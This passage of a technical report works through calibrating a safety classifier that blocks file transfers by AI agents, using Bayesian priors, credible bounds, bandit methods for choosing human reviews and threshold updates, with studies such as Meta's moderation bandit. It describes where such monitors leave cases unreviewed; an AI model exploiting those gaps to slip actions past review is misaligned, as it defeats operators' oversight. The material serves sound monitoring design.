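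It also has to allow for how common harm is. About half of the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful, whereas in the running example 1 action in 100 is. Moving from the first setting to the second multiplies the odds of harm by 1/99. A calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 on the balanced test set, but to odds of 4 to 99 in the provider's traffic, or about a 4% chance of harm. (This assumes that harmful actions get the same spread of scores in both settings, and that acceptable ones do too.)

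A model that is well calibrated on average can still have large errors at individual tenants. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across the datasets of user messages that Liu and colleagues tested. If tenants differ as much as those datasets do, a prior based on scores should be weak enough for a few dozen local cases to correct it.

### When the prior and the tenant's cases disagree

If Beta(2, 8) describes the tenants well, a tenant should release 9 or more of 12 blocks about once in 170 times. A result that unlikely suggests that this tenant is unusual or that something is wrong with its labels. The ordinary update doesn't check for this and averages the two sources as usual.

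A mixture prior adds such a step. Suppose the provider puts 80% of its belief on Beta(2, 8) and the other 20% on Beta(1, 1), a flat prior under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It updates each part separately and then reweights the parts by how well each predicted the result. The probability of exactly 9 releases in 12 is

$$\binom{12}{9}\frac{B(11,11)}{B(2,8)} \approx 0.0041$$

under Beta(2, 8), where $B$ is the Beta function, the constant that makes the distribution's total probability equal 1. Under the flat prior all 13 possible counts are equally likely, so the probability is $1/13 \approx 0.077$. The new weight on the Beta(2, 8) part is

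$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0041}{0.8 \times 0.0041 + 0.2 \times 0.077} \approx 0.18.$$

The Beta(2, 8) part has become Beta(11, 11), with mean 0.50, and the flat part has become Beta(10, 4), with mean 0.71. With weights of 18% and 82%, the overall mean is about 0.68. The provider has mostly set aside what it knew about other tenants. If this tenant had released only 3 of the 12, the weight on the Beta(2, 8) part would have risen to 89% and the overall mean would have been 0.23.

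Clinical trials have faced the same problem. A trial needs fewer new patients if it can reuse results from the control groups of earlier trials, but those patients may have differed from the current ones. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) mixes a prior built from the earlier trials with a vague one, so that the old results lose influence if they conflict with the new data. The method has since become established. The US drug regulator, the FDA, issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the draft includes mixture priors among its safeguards and asks sponsors to report a prior's influence as an effective sample size. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive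 Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues) describes a software package that builds priors of this family from historical data, including yes-or-no outcomes.

The starting weights are hard to justify. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* treats the weight on the vague part as the probability that old and new data conflict. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* reports the objection that this probability depends on the investigators' confidence in the old data. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* acknowledges that, in practice, researchers often pick the weight that keeps false positives acceptably rare. A provider could choose its weights this way by simulating tenants with known rates.

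In the running example, the choice matters less than one might expect. A starting weight of 50% on Beta(2, 8) gives a mean of 0.70, 95% gives 0.61, and 99% gives 0.53. Only a provider that almost rules out unusual tenants gets an answer close to the ordinary update.

Mixture priors are riskier with overrides than with trial data, because a conflict with the prior may come from careless reviewers, whereas in a trial it usually suggests that the patients are different. At a tenant where only 20% of blocks are false, the tired reviewers in the previous section would release about 88% of the queue. Nine releases out of 12 would be ordinary for them, yet the mixture prior would give their clicks more weight. When the weight on the shared prior falls sharply, the provider should test the reviewers on cases with known answers before it changes anything.

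### Posterior mean or lower credible bound

Suppose the provider considers a narrower permission, for files that this tenant sends to its auditor. The 20% average for the whole category is weak evidence about that destination, so the provider starts from the flat prior. After $n$ releases and no refusals, the posterior is Beta($n+1$, 1), with mean $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The mean equals the threshold of 20/21 after 19 releases and exceeds it after 20.

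At that point there is still a 36% probability that the true share is below the threshold. A stricter test uses a lower credible bound, a value that the true share exceeds with a stated probability, here 95%. Under Beta($n+1$, 1), the probability that the share is below $x$ is $x^{n+1}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound

$$L = 0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

After 20 releases, $L$ is only 0.87, and it passes 20/21 after 61 releases. The table gives the number of releases needed for this tenant and for the two other tenants with different leak costs.

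| Cost of a missed harm | Share that must be acceptable | Mean passes, no refusals | Lower bound passes, no refusals | Lower bound passes, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 20 | 61 | 96 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 100 | 301 | 476 |

These counts depend on the flat prior. With a Beta(2, 8) prior, it would take 159 straight releases for the mean to pass 0.952, because the prior already counts as eight harmful cases. The mixture prior requires the same 20 and 61 releases as the flat prior, since a long run of releases leaves almost no weight on its Beta(2, 8) part.

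The provider has good reason to use the posterior mean, because the expected loss from allowing an action depends only on that mean. If the posterior were exactly right, releasing after 20 would therefore minimise the expected loss on the next action. Waiting for 61 means sending up to 41 more files to a reviewer, and nearly all of them are probably fine.

But a mistaken block is easier to discover than a mistaken permission, because reviewers see only blocked actions unless the provider keeps reviewing some allowed ones (for example by Thompson sampling, covered in the next section).

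The flat prior may also be too favorable, and a provider that applies one test to many tenants will then make many mistakes. Suppose the true acceptable share for such destinations is 90%, which is below the threshold, at all 200 tenants. About 24 of them would start with 20 releases in a row by luck, while fewer than one, on average, would start with 61. Refusals have to stay in the record, because restarting the count after each one makes this much worse. At a true share of 90%, a run of 20 turns up after 72 cases on average.

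The lower bound is the better test for a permission that will stand for months with little review. LiSA, the adaptive guardrail proposed by Kim and colleagues and described in a later section, also uses a lower bound.

### Repeated cases, wrong labels and old evidence

The count of 61 assumes that each release is independent evidence. If an employee sends the auditor five files from the same folder on one afternoon, a reviewer who releases the first will probably release the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of cases in a batch and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With batches of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, and 61 releases count as about 20 independent ones. Models can also include the correlation directly, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*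 (2025) does for repeated judgements by a language model.

Wrong labels can do more damage. At a tenant where only 20% of blocks are false, the tired reviewers would release 20 blocks in a row about one time in twelve. If the provider knows their error rates, it can account for them in the update by replacing $\theta$ with the release rate $r$ from the previous section's correction formula. For these reviewers, the lower bound then passes 0.952 only after about 550 straight releases, so using better reviewers would be more practical than waiting for that many.

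The update also ignores the order of the cases, so it treats the rate as fixed. Suppose a tenant has sent its auditor 500 files over 50 months, all of them acceptable, and then changes auditors, so that any file sent to the old address is now a leak. With the flat prior, the posterior mean would stay above 0.952 until reviewers had refused 25 of these leaks.

The usual remedy is to discount old evidence. Each month, before adding the new cases, the provider multiplies its stored counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1:

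$$s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + \text{new releases}, \qquad f_t = \lambda f_{t-1} + \text{new refusals}.$$

The posterior is Beta($a+s_t$, $b+f_t$). Because the prior doesn't fade, the estimate for a tenant with no new cases drifts back towards it. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a case loses half its weight in six to seven months. At 10 a month, the 500 old releases count as about 100, and 5 refusals are enough to bring the mean below the threshold.

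Forgetting also limits how much evidence a tenant can build up. With $n$ cases a month, the total weight cannot exceed $n/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, a tenant with 6 clean releases a month levels off at 60 and never passes the lower-bound test, while one with 7 eventually does. If the provider then stops reviewing the second tenant's files, its weighted count falls from 70 to 57 within two months and the permission lapses. Regular audits would keep the permission in force, and without them the provider has no current evidence that it is still safe.

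Refusals are discounted too. At the same rate, a leak that a reviewer caught a year ago counts as only 0.28 of a case, so a cautious provider might discount refusals more slowly than releases. Gradual discounting also handles sudden change poorly. Wu and colleagues consider *Bayesian-Agent*, which doesn't discount old results in its basic update, less suitable for highly unstable settings. Even with discounting, the old auditor's address would stay open until several leaks had been discovered. If the tenant tells the provider about the new auditor, the provider should close the old permission that day and start a new count.

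## Choosing which cases people review with bandit methods

A provider with 200 tenants can't review every file, so it must choose which cases a person looks at. It gets true answers only for those cases, so the choice also limits what it can learn. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and learns what a machine pays only by playing it. A bandit method must divide its choices between options that already look good (exploiting) and options about which little is known (exploring).

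Social media companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki et al., 2022) describes a system at Meta, where about 15,000 reviewers were checking over 2 million posts a day in December 2021. The system treats the decision about each post as a bandit with a single arm. Pulling the arm means sending the post to a reviewer, who determines how severe any violation is. The severity remains unknown if the post is left up without review.

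### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

Suppose the provider audits two groups of transfers that the classifier allowed. Reviewers have found 6 harmful transfers among 50 uploads to cloud storage and none among 2 transfers to a new file-sharing service. The first Beta parameter here counts harmful cases, since the purpose of an audit is to find harm. If both groups start at Beta(1, 9), the posteriors are Beta(7, 53) for cloud storage, with a mean of 11.7%, and Beta(1, 11) for the file-sharing service, with a mean of 8.3%. A provider that always audits the group with the higher mean will keep auditing cloud storage for a long time, even though two cases are too few to estimate the file-sharing service's rate of harm well.

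Thompson sampling brings chance into the choice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, set it out in four steps, which in this example are:

1. Draw one value at random from each group's posterior.
2. Review a case from the group with the higher draw.
3. Record the reviewer's answer.
4. Update that group's posterior and return to the first step.

With these posteriors, the file-sharing service gets the higher draw 28% of the time. If its reviews keep finding no problems, its posterior moves down and narrows, and it gets the higher draw less often. Each step takes almost no computing for a Beta posterior. Li and colleagues explain that exact posteriors require a lot of computing for large neural networks, so their method approximates the draw with a set of related models.

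The upper confidence bound (UCB) method ranks the groups by an optimistic estimate of how often a review will find harm, instead of by a random draw. If the provider sets the bound so that the harmful share has a 95% probability of being below it, the bound is about 19% for cloud storage and 24% for the file-sharing service, so the next review goes to the file-sharing service. After about four more clean reviews there, its bound drops below 19% and cloud storage comes first again.

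With Thompson sampling, the provider can estimate each group's probability of review by repeating the draw a few thousand times, then save it for use as $\pi_i$ in the inverse-probability weighting described earlier. UCB always makes the same choice from the same data, so a case's probability of review is either 0 or 1 and the weighting fails. A provider that uses UCB needs a separate random audit to estimate how much harm gets through.

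### Exploring with reviewers' time or with tenants' files

In the audit example, exploring takes only reviewers' time. A bandit could also control the release of blocked transfers. For each one, the system would draw a value for the acceptable share and allow the transfer without review if the draw exceeded 20/21, the threshold in the running example.

With a flat prior and no evidence, a draw exceeds 20/21 with probability 1/21. If each of the 200 tenants attempts 100 such transfers on the first day, and no results come back until the evening, the system allows about 950 of the 20,000. If 90% of those are acceptable, about 95 are leaks. At a loss of 20 per leak, the total loss is 1,900, whereas blocking the same 950 transfers would have produced a loss of about 860.

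If the system draws once per tenant each morning and applies the result all day, it still allows about 950 transfers on average, but they all belong to nine or ten tenants whose files go out unchecked.

UCB is more erratic here. Under a flat prior, the acceptable share is below 0.975 with 97.5% probability, so a system that uses this bound allows all 20,000 transfers. With the 95% bound, the estimate is 0.95, just under the 0.952 threshold, and the system allows none. An engineer could easily mistake the choice between the two bounds for a technical detail. An optimistic bound is suitable for choosing which cases people review, but for release the provider should use the pessimistic lower credible bound from the previous section.

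Exploring by review also has a much lower expected loss. A review has a loss of 0.2, as assumed earlier, compared with an expected loss of 2 for allowing a transfer that has a 90% chance of being acceptable. A reviewer also gives an answer every time, whereas allowing a transfer reveals a leak only if somebody notices it. Suppose 80% of transfers to some destination are acceptable and tenants notice 1 leak in 10. A system that counts every transfer without a reported leak as acceptable will record 98% of them as acceptable and open the permission, although 20% are leaks.

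After a permission has passed the lower-bound test, the provider can use Thompson sampling more safely by sending transfers with low draws to a reviewer and releasing the rest automatically. After 61 straight releases from a flat prior, this sends about 5% of transfers to reviewers. After 200, it sends only 1 in 18,000, which is too few to notice that a tenant has changed auditors. The provider should therefore set a minimum review rate, such as 1%, regardless of the record.

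### Wrong priors and warm starts

The flat prior caused the first-day leaks, and the obvious remedy is to base the prior on other tenants' records. With a Beta(2, 8) prior, a draw exceeds 20/21 about once in 4.4 billion times, so at 20,000 transfers a day the system would allow one transfer about every 600 years.

That is safe, but if the system learns only from transfers it allows, it will never get evidence that the prior is wrong. A tenant whose transfers are all acceptable would stay blocked indefinitely. The prior does much less damage if people review some blocked transfers, because the system then gets evidence even about transfers it blocks. After reviewers release about 75 blocked transfers in a row, the system would allow 1 transfer in 21, the same rate at which the flat prior started.

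If the prior is too high instead, the outcomes of allowed transfers correct it, but tenants suffer leaks in the meantime. Suppose the provider starts at Beta(98, 2), which has a mean of 98%, for a destination where only 80% of transfers are acceptable. The sampler allows about 95% of them at first. It takes about 18 transfers, including roughly four leaks, to bring the posterior mean below the threshold, and even then the sampler still allows about half. This assumes that the provider finds out about every leak. If it learns of only 1 in 10, the recorded leak rate is about 2%, which matches the prior, so the error isn't corrected.

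A warm start sets the bandit's initial estimates from existing labelled data. The labels have to come from cases like those the bandit will choose from. For example, last month's reviews of blocked transfers would be a poor starting point for auditing allowed ones, because the classifier blocked those transfers for looking dangerous.

The same partial feedback affects a model that is first trained with supervision and then updated from its own decisions. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested this with small language models that choose one answer from a list. After training on labelled examples, each model answered questions in a new domain and received feedback only on whether its chosen answer was right. It usually chose according to its own probabilities, but made one choice in ten at random so that every option had some chance of being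 chosen.

A common way to use such a log is to train on the confirmed answers and discard the rest. Yuan compared this with a method that also lowers the probability of answers that turned out wrong. With 5,000 interactions about banking queries, the second method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate and better calibrated. The difference was larger among answers given with at least 95% confidence. In one run, the model trained only on confirmed answers reached that confidence on 91.6% of questions and got 5.8% of those wrong. The other model reached it on 74.3% and got 1.4% of those wrong.

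In the running example, automatic release requires a chance of harm below 4.8%, so only the second error rate would be low enough. Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels and used few training runs, and none of the tasks concerned safety. But a classifier that learns only from decisions people confirmed could well become overconfident for the same reason. The provider should train on reversals as well as confirmations, and keep a record of the probability with which the system made each choice.

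### Meta's calibration bandit

Meta's system is an early deployed example of a bandit that decides what human moderators see. (Meta has since begun moving moderation to language models, which a later section covers.) Meta had first assigned a fixed share of its reviewers to each type of violation, but fixed shares couldn't adapt to sudden changes in what people posted. It then ranked all posts with a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE). WPIE was more accurate overall but less precise on particular violations than the models built for them.

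The bandit combined those specialist models. Some used machine learning and others were hand-written rules, so a score of 0.8 from one didn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. The system divided each model's scores into ranges and learned a separate weight for each range. This is a piecewise-linear calibration, because within a range the estimated severity is the score multiplied by a constant. A post's overall estimate was the highest that any model gave it:

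$$\hat{y} = \max_i \,(\beta_{i,j} + u_{i,j})\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the score from model $i$, $j$ is the range that the score falls into, $\beta_{i,j}$ is the weight and $u_{i,j}$ is the UCB term, a bonus for uncertainty. The system computed both from the posts that reviewers had already seen in that range:

$$\beta_{i,j} = \frac{\sum x_i y}{\sum x_i^2}, \qquad u_{i,j} = \sigma_{i,j}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\sum x_i^2}}.$$

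Here $y$ is the severity the reviewer found, which is 0 for a post that broke no rule. The constant $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true weight exceeds the bound, and $\sigma_{i,j}$ measures how widely severity varies around the prediction.

The next table shows the effect of the bonus, assuming that every reviewed post scored 0.8, the weight is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\delta$ is 0.05.

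| Posts already reviewed | Bonus | Estimated severity of the next post |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

A post flagged by a new model therefore moves ahead of an equally suspicious post flagged by an old one, until reviewers have seen enough of the new model's results. Meta relied on this after the 2021 European football final, when users posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Retraining a model would have taken too long, so engineers wrote a narrow rule for those emojis in posts about football. Avadhanula and colleagues explain that the bandit can quickly learn how useful such a rule is and reduce its weight once the trend has passed.

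The system updated its weights every five minutes. It stored running totals for the sums above, which replaced tens of thousands of database queries with a single look-up. It discounted each label by the hours since the post had arrived, much as the provider discounts old overrides, and dropped labels beyond a fixed age. To order the queue, it multiplied each post's estimated severity by its predicted future views plus a constant, so that severe posts with few viewers still counted. It then gave priority to the posts whose value was changing fastest.

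Meta tested the bandit against WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by WPIE. Meta excluded the Dari, Pashto and Urdu language markets partway through because of world events. With the same number of reviewers, the total value of the violations found was 13% higher under the bandit than under WPIE (95% interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the bandit, or roughly 390 more full-time reviewers.

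The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to no gain. The test also compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from exploring and how much from using the specialist models again. The measure gives credit for severe posts with many predicted viewers but subtracts nothing for acceptable posts that the platform took down, so a provider that copied the design would have to add a penalty for false blocks.

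The team chose UCB because it outperformed Thompson sampling in a simulator that used 30 days of past data. That data presumably contained labels only for posts the old system had sent to reviewers, which makes it hard to simulate choices the old system would never have made. The result is a reason to test both methods, but it doesn't show which would work better for a provider with 200 tenants and far fewer reviews.

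### Limited reviewers and growing queues

Meta's queue ordering accounts for the scarcity of reviewers, but the UCB term reflects only the system's uncertainty. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, include the wait for review in the decision about which posts to send to reviewers. In their model, the system first keeps or removes each new post, then decides whether to add it to the review queue. The first decision stands while the post waits.

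Sending every post to people fails if posts arrive faster than people can review them. In one of their examples, a post arrives every period but the reviewer takes two periods on average to review one, so the queue keeps growing and most posts expire before anyone reaches them. If no posts go to people, every mistake lasts for the life of the post.

Their rule adds a post of type $k$ to the queue only if

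$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post and the system makes the better of its two choices, $\ell_k$ is how long the post will attract viewers, and $Q_k$ is how many posts of the same type are already waiting. The constant $\beta$ sets how much waiting the operator accepts. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, posts last 100 periods, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 per period. If half the posts of a type are harmful, the expected loss is 0.5 per post, and the system adds another to the review queue while up to five are waiting. If 95% are harmful, removing them all reduces the expected loss to 0.05 per post, and the system adds one only when none is waiting. Reviewers therefore spend their time on posts where a person is likely to change the outcome, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones.

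The rule depends on $r_k$, which UCB replaces with an optimistic estimate. Lykouris and Weng prove that this can leave an entire type of content unreviewed. In their counterexample, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system has no data on videos at the start. Text posts last much longer, so more of them wait for review, and reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue. With probability at least $1 - 2/T$, nobody reviews any videos over $T$ periods. Without data, the system estimates the average harm of a video as zero and leaves all videos up.

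UCB fails here because it counts only the benefit of correcting the post under review and leaves out how the label would help with later posts. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue, which holds at most one post and is always reviewed first. A post enters this queue if it is still uncertain whether posts of its type do more harm than good on average.

The problem in the counterexample could easily arise in the provider's system. A busy destination with borderline files would take up the reviewers' time, and they might never see files from a new destination with little traffic. Reserving one review slot for whichever group has the least certain answer would prevent that and take little of the reviewers' time. Reviewers are also always right in the model. If they tire as in Turan's model, a long queue may make labels less accurate as well as delay them.

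### Asking an expert only when uncertain

Another approach lets the system act alone unless its estimate is too uncertain. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary UCB, which picks the action with the best optimistic estimate. MixUCB then computes a pessimistic estimate for the same action. If the gap between the two reaches a threshold $\Delta$, an expert decides instead, and the system learns from the expert's choice.

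Unlike plain UCB, this guarantees that any action the system takes alone is at most $\Delta$ worse, on average, than the best one available, as long as the true values lie within the estimated ranges. Su and colleagues also show that the number of questions grows very slowly over time, with an upper bound proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

The guarantee is only as strict as the threshold $\Delta$. The experiments used values from 0.5 to 0.75, with rewards mostly between 0 and 1. If a leak counted as a loss of 1 on that scale, a threshold of 0.5 would allow an expected loss of half a leak per action. A provider that would accept an expected loss of at most one false block per action, which is a twentieth as bad as a leak, needs a threshold of 0.05. That makes the limit on the number of questions 100 times higher than at 0.5.

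Su and colleagues tested MixUCB for about 300 steps on artificial data and on three real datasets, covering robot feeding, heart disease and medical images. On the artificial data, the version that saw only the expert's choice stopped asking the expert after about 100 steps, while the versions that also saw rewards stopped within 30. But the simulated expert often chose badly, and two of the three versions earned less in total than plain UCB with no expert. On the real data, MixUCB did better than plain UCB, partly because the simulated experts gave good advice. On the two medical datasets, two of the versions got the correct answer every time they asked. A provider whose reviewers release almost everything is unlikely to have that advantage.

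Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, instead request human feedback when the entropy of the system's choices is high, which means that it divides them fairly evenly between the options. Entropy is easy to compute but can mislead when some mistakes are much worse than others. With no evidence, the release sampler described above allows 1 transfer in 21. Its entropy is 0.19, far below the maximum of 0.69 for two options, so it looks fairly certain. After 20 straight releases, it allows 64% of transfers and its entropy rises to 0.65. An entropy trigger would therefore request more human feedback after 20 good results than at the start, when there was no evidence. For a release decision, the width of the posterior is a better guide.

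### Delayed and batched answers

In textbook bandit problems, each result arrives before the next choice. Reviewers may take hours or days, and many systems update once per batch. This delay affects UCB most, because it repeats the same choice until the data change. In the audit example, a provider that used UCB and updated once a day would send all of the day's reviews to the file-sharing service, even though six clean results in total would have been enough for UCB to switch services. Thompson sampling would send about 28% of the reviews to file sharing and the rest to cloud storage. Meta's five-minute updates reduced the problem for UCB.

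Delay can also bias the record. Reviewers may release an obviously harmless file within a minute but spend a week asking the tenant about a doubtful one. In the previous section's example, reviewers released 9 of a tenant's 12 blocked transfers. If the nine releases arrive on the first day and the three refusals a week later, the posterior mean of the release rate, starting from a flat prior, is 0.91 after the first day and falls to 0.71 after the refusals. The provider can avoid this by waiting until reviewers have decided every case in a batch before updating the estimate, or by counting unfinished cases as refusals when making release decisions.

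Much of the research on delayed feedback doesn't fit a review queue. As Lykouris and Weng point out, it usually assumes that delays don't depend on what the method does. In a queue, every case the system adds makes the others wait longer.

Conditions can also change between batches. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026) studies online services that use the common version of Thompson sampling, which keeps two counters per option. Suppose two designs lead to purchases from 10% and 12% of visitors on weekdays, and both rates halve at the weekend. The stored rates are now wrong, but the second design is still better. Kim's method stores how the options compare and estimates the general level again for each batch. In simulations with a changing level, the best option ended with less than half the traffic in 7 of 20 runs of the usual method, which never happened with Kim's method. The benefit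 was much smaller in a simulation built from 71 real experiments. In 58 of them, the two methods' expected clicks differed by no more than 0.1%.

Comparing groups could help a provider decide which to audit first, since harm may rise in all of them during an attack without changing their order much. The comparison isn't enough for deciding whether to release a file, because that depends on whether the acceptable share is above 0.952, which the provider can't tell without also knowing the general level.

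### A sampler that did not learn

A bandit can also fail because the answers never reach it. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report finding this in their own software, which stores and retrieves memories for AI agents. The software used Thompson sampling to choose retrieval settings. After 5,657 recorded choices, all 459 options still had a posterior mean of exactly 0.5, the same as the prior, so the sampler did not favor any of them.

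When the software had no evidence about a choice, it recorded a reward of 0.5, halfway between failure and success, which adds 0.5 to each Beta parameter. The bandit's log didn't include individual rewards, and its totals show only that they averaged 0.5 for each option. But the log for a second learner in the same software did include individual rewards, and all 629 were exactly 0.5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues traced the failure to more than one fault and can't say how much each contributed. Nothing crashed and the counters kept rising, but the software had stopped writing the records that later outcomes were supposed to update. In addition, one component labelled some sessions with placeholder identifiers, while another deliberately ignored placeholders when matching outcomes to choices. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they prevented any outcome from matching.

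Recording 0.5 for "no evidence" is worse than recording nothing. It leaves the mean in place but narrows the posterior, as if the system had observed an average result. From Beta(1, 1), a single success moves the mean by 0.167. After 200 of these neutral rewards, it moves the mean by only 0.0025. The neutral rewards also make some options more likely than others to have the highest draw, without any evidence that they are better. In a simulation of three options with the same mean, Beta(1, 1), Beta(10, 10) and Beta(100, 100), the first had the highest draw 45% of the time and the last 26%.

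The fault would be harder to spot in the running example. Suppose reviewers leave 100 requests about a tenant unanswered, and the system records each one as 0.5. A Beta(2, 8) prior becomes Beta(52, 58), and its mean rises from 20% to 47%. The tenant would appear to the provider to have many false blocks, although nobody has reviewed any files.

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a check that compares each posterior mean with the prior mean after enough observations. It would have caught their fault, but it would miss the provider's because the mean has moved in that case. It can also raise a false alarm when good and bad results happen to balance. The provider would do better to store every reward separately and count how many equal the default. It should also compare the number of rewards with the number of decisions reviewers made. Planted cases with known answers test the whole path, because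 each one should change the right tenant's counts by exactly one.

The repaired software does not change the posterior when it has no evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested one of the repairs in a simulation of 120 retrievals. No posterior moved while the identifier mismatch was in place, but once it was removed, the posteriors of all 82 options that the sampler had tried moved away from the prior. In a third run with no relevant outcomes, no posterior moved, which was the correct result. But in their own installation, only 12 of the next 60 choices received an outcome, each outcome was again exactly 0.5, and all 165 options were still at their prior mean.

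## Deciding whether to change stored cases, written rules, thresholds or model weights

Suppose reviewers at one tenant have released 61 files in a row to the firm's auditor, and each release is independent evidence. The lower credible bound for this destination has passed 20/21, so the provider has good grounds to allow such files automatically. To do so, it could store the released files as examples, write a rule about the auditor, raise the category's blocking threshold, reword the policy given to the classifier, or retrain the classifier. Any of these changes could let the 62nd file through, but they differ greatly in what else they would allow.

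### Five places to put a correction

A stored case is a past item saved with its corrected label. Some systems apply it only to an exact repeat, such as the same file going to the same address, while others look up similar cases and show them to the model that makes the decision. A written rule covers a whole class of items, such as every file sent to the auditor's domain. Policy text is the set of instructions a language model reads each time it classifies something, such as those for Claude Code's auto mode. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

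| Where the correction goes | Time to take effect | What else it changes | How to undo it | Reviewed cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored case | Minutes | Nothing, or similar items if the system looks those up | Delete the case | 1 |
| Written rule | Minutes to a day | Everything the wording covers | Delete the rule | None if an administrator states a permission; from 5 to over 100 if software infers it |
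| Threshold | Minutes, once results are in | Every item that scores between the old and new values | Restore the old value | Hundreds to thousands |
| Policy text | Hours to days | Possibly any decision in the category | Restore the old text | Dozens to find the fault, and more to check the new wording |
| Weights | Weeks | Possibly any decision | Restore the old weights, which also removes every other correction in that update | Hundreds or more, plus old cases |

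The times and counts are rough and vary by system. Undoing a change affects only future decisions, since nobody can recall a file that has already left the company.

### A procedure for choosing

The provider should try the narrowest change first and move to a wider one only if the narrow one can't fix the problem.

1. Run the item again on the current version. If the classifier now gets it right, keep the item as a test case and change nothing.
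2. If someone stopped a harmful item, block exact repeats at that tenant the same day, then continue with the steps below to deal with similar items.
3. Ask whether the right answer depends on a fact about the tenant. If it does, have an administrator confirm the fact and add it to the tenant's local layer.
4. Otherwise, give the item and the policy text to two people who haven't seen the classifier's decision. If the text leads them to a wrong answer, or to different answers, rewrite the text.
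5. If both get the right answer from the text, the classifier is misreading the item, so collect similar errors. If these are of many kinds and score close to the threshold, consider moving the threshold.
6. If the errors share a pattern, describe it in the policy text. Retrain the classifier if it doesn't read a policy, or if it keeps making the mistake.

The decision about the auditor's files ends at step 3. If an administrator confirms the relationship on the first day, reviewers don't have to make most of the 61 releases. A spreadsheet of made-up sample data that the classifier mistook for client records goes past step 3, because no fact about the tenant explains the mistake. Two readers of the policy would probably both call the file acceptable. The provider should therefore collect other blocked sample data, add a sentence about sample data to the policy text, and consider retraining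 only if the blocks continue.

### Moving a threshold

In the provider's monthly traffic, 400 allowed actions scored just below the blocking threshold, and 16 of them were harmful. Lowering the threshold to block all 400 would prevent 16 missed harms but add 384 false blocks. If each missed harm counts as a loss of 20 and each false block as a loss of 1, the total loss would rise by 64. If each missed harm counts as 100, the total loss would fall by 1,216. The break-even value is 24, so tenants who put the loss from a missed harm above 24 need a lower threshold than tenants who put it below 24.

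The provider would need about 2,500 reviews to be 95% confident of this, because the harmful share in that group is 4% and blocking is worthwhile only above 4.8%. Collecting that many would mean reviewing every action in the group for more than six months. If the true share were 10%, about 130 reviews would be enough.

Traffic also changes while the provider waits for answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, adjust a threshold under both conditions, although their subject is satellite images of the ocean. A model sharpens a coarse image, the threshold determines which parts of it to trust, and the true image arrives seven days later. Each day the method takes the 60 most recent decisions with known outcomes and works out $v_t$, the share that exceeded the accepted error. It then updates an internal target $a_t$:

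$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta(\alpha - v_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share the operator accepts and $\eta$ sets how fast the method reacts. Finally, it picks the threshold whose past record comes closest to the internal target. If the operator accepts 5%, the recent share is 8% and $\eta$ is 0.1, the target drops from 5% to 4.7% and the next threshold will tend to be stricter.

A high $\eta$ makes the threshold overreact to chance variation, and a low one makes it adapt slowly. CARM runs four values side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently done best. On one stream of ocean data with a 10% limit, CARM cut the share of days over the limit from 43.5% with a fixed threshold to 9.4%, but it also shrank the trusted part of the image from 57.5% to 41.7%. Each value of $\eta$ did nearly as well alone (9.5% to 10.4%), so almost all the gain came from adapting the threshold rather than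 from combining values, and a provider could start with one value.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the long-run average risk stays within the limit if the strictest available threshold is safe enough every day. The proof holds however the data change, and it requires every outcome to arrive after the same delay. But overrides arrive after varying delays, and most allowed files never get a review. The average can also stay within the limit when one tenant has many leaks and the other 199 have none.

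A provider that runs several classifiers can instead change how much weight it gives each one. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) trained three classifiers from existing language models. Two share the same base model and the same 11,000 training examples, but one treats the label "Needs Caution" as unsafe and the other treats it as safe. On the team's own test set, the strict version had an F1 score of 0.85 and the lenient one 0.76. On a set of examples published by OpenAI, the lenient version scored 0.77 and the strict one 0.68. The better choice depends on whose policy the operator wants to enforce, so AEGIS learns how much weight to give each classifier from human feedback after deployment. A single human label can inform all three of these weights because the system can compare it with each classifier's answer.

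The framework comes with a limit on regret, which is the extra loss compared with always using the classifier that turns out best:

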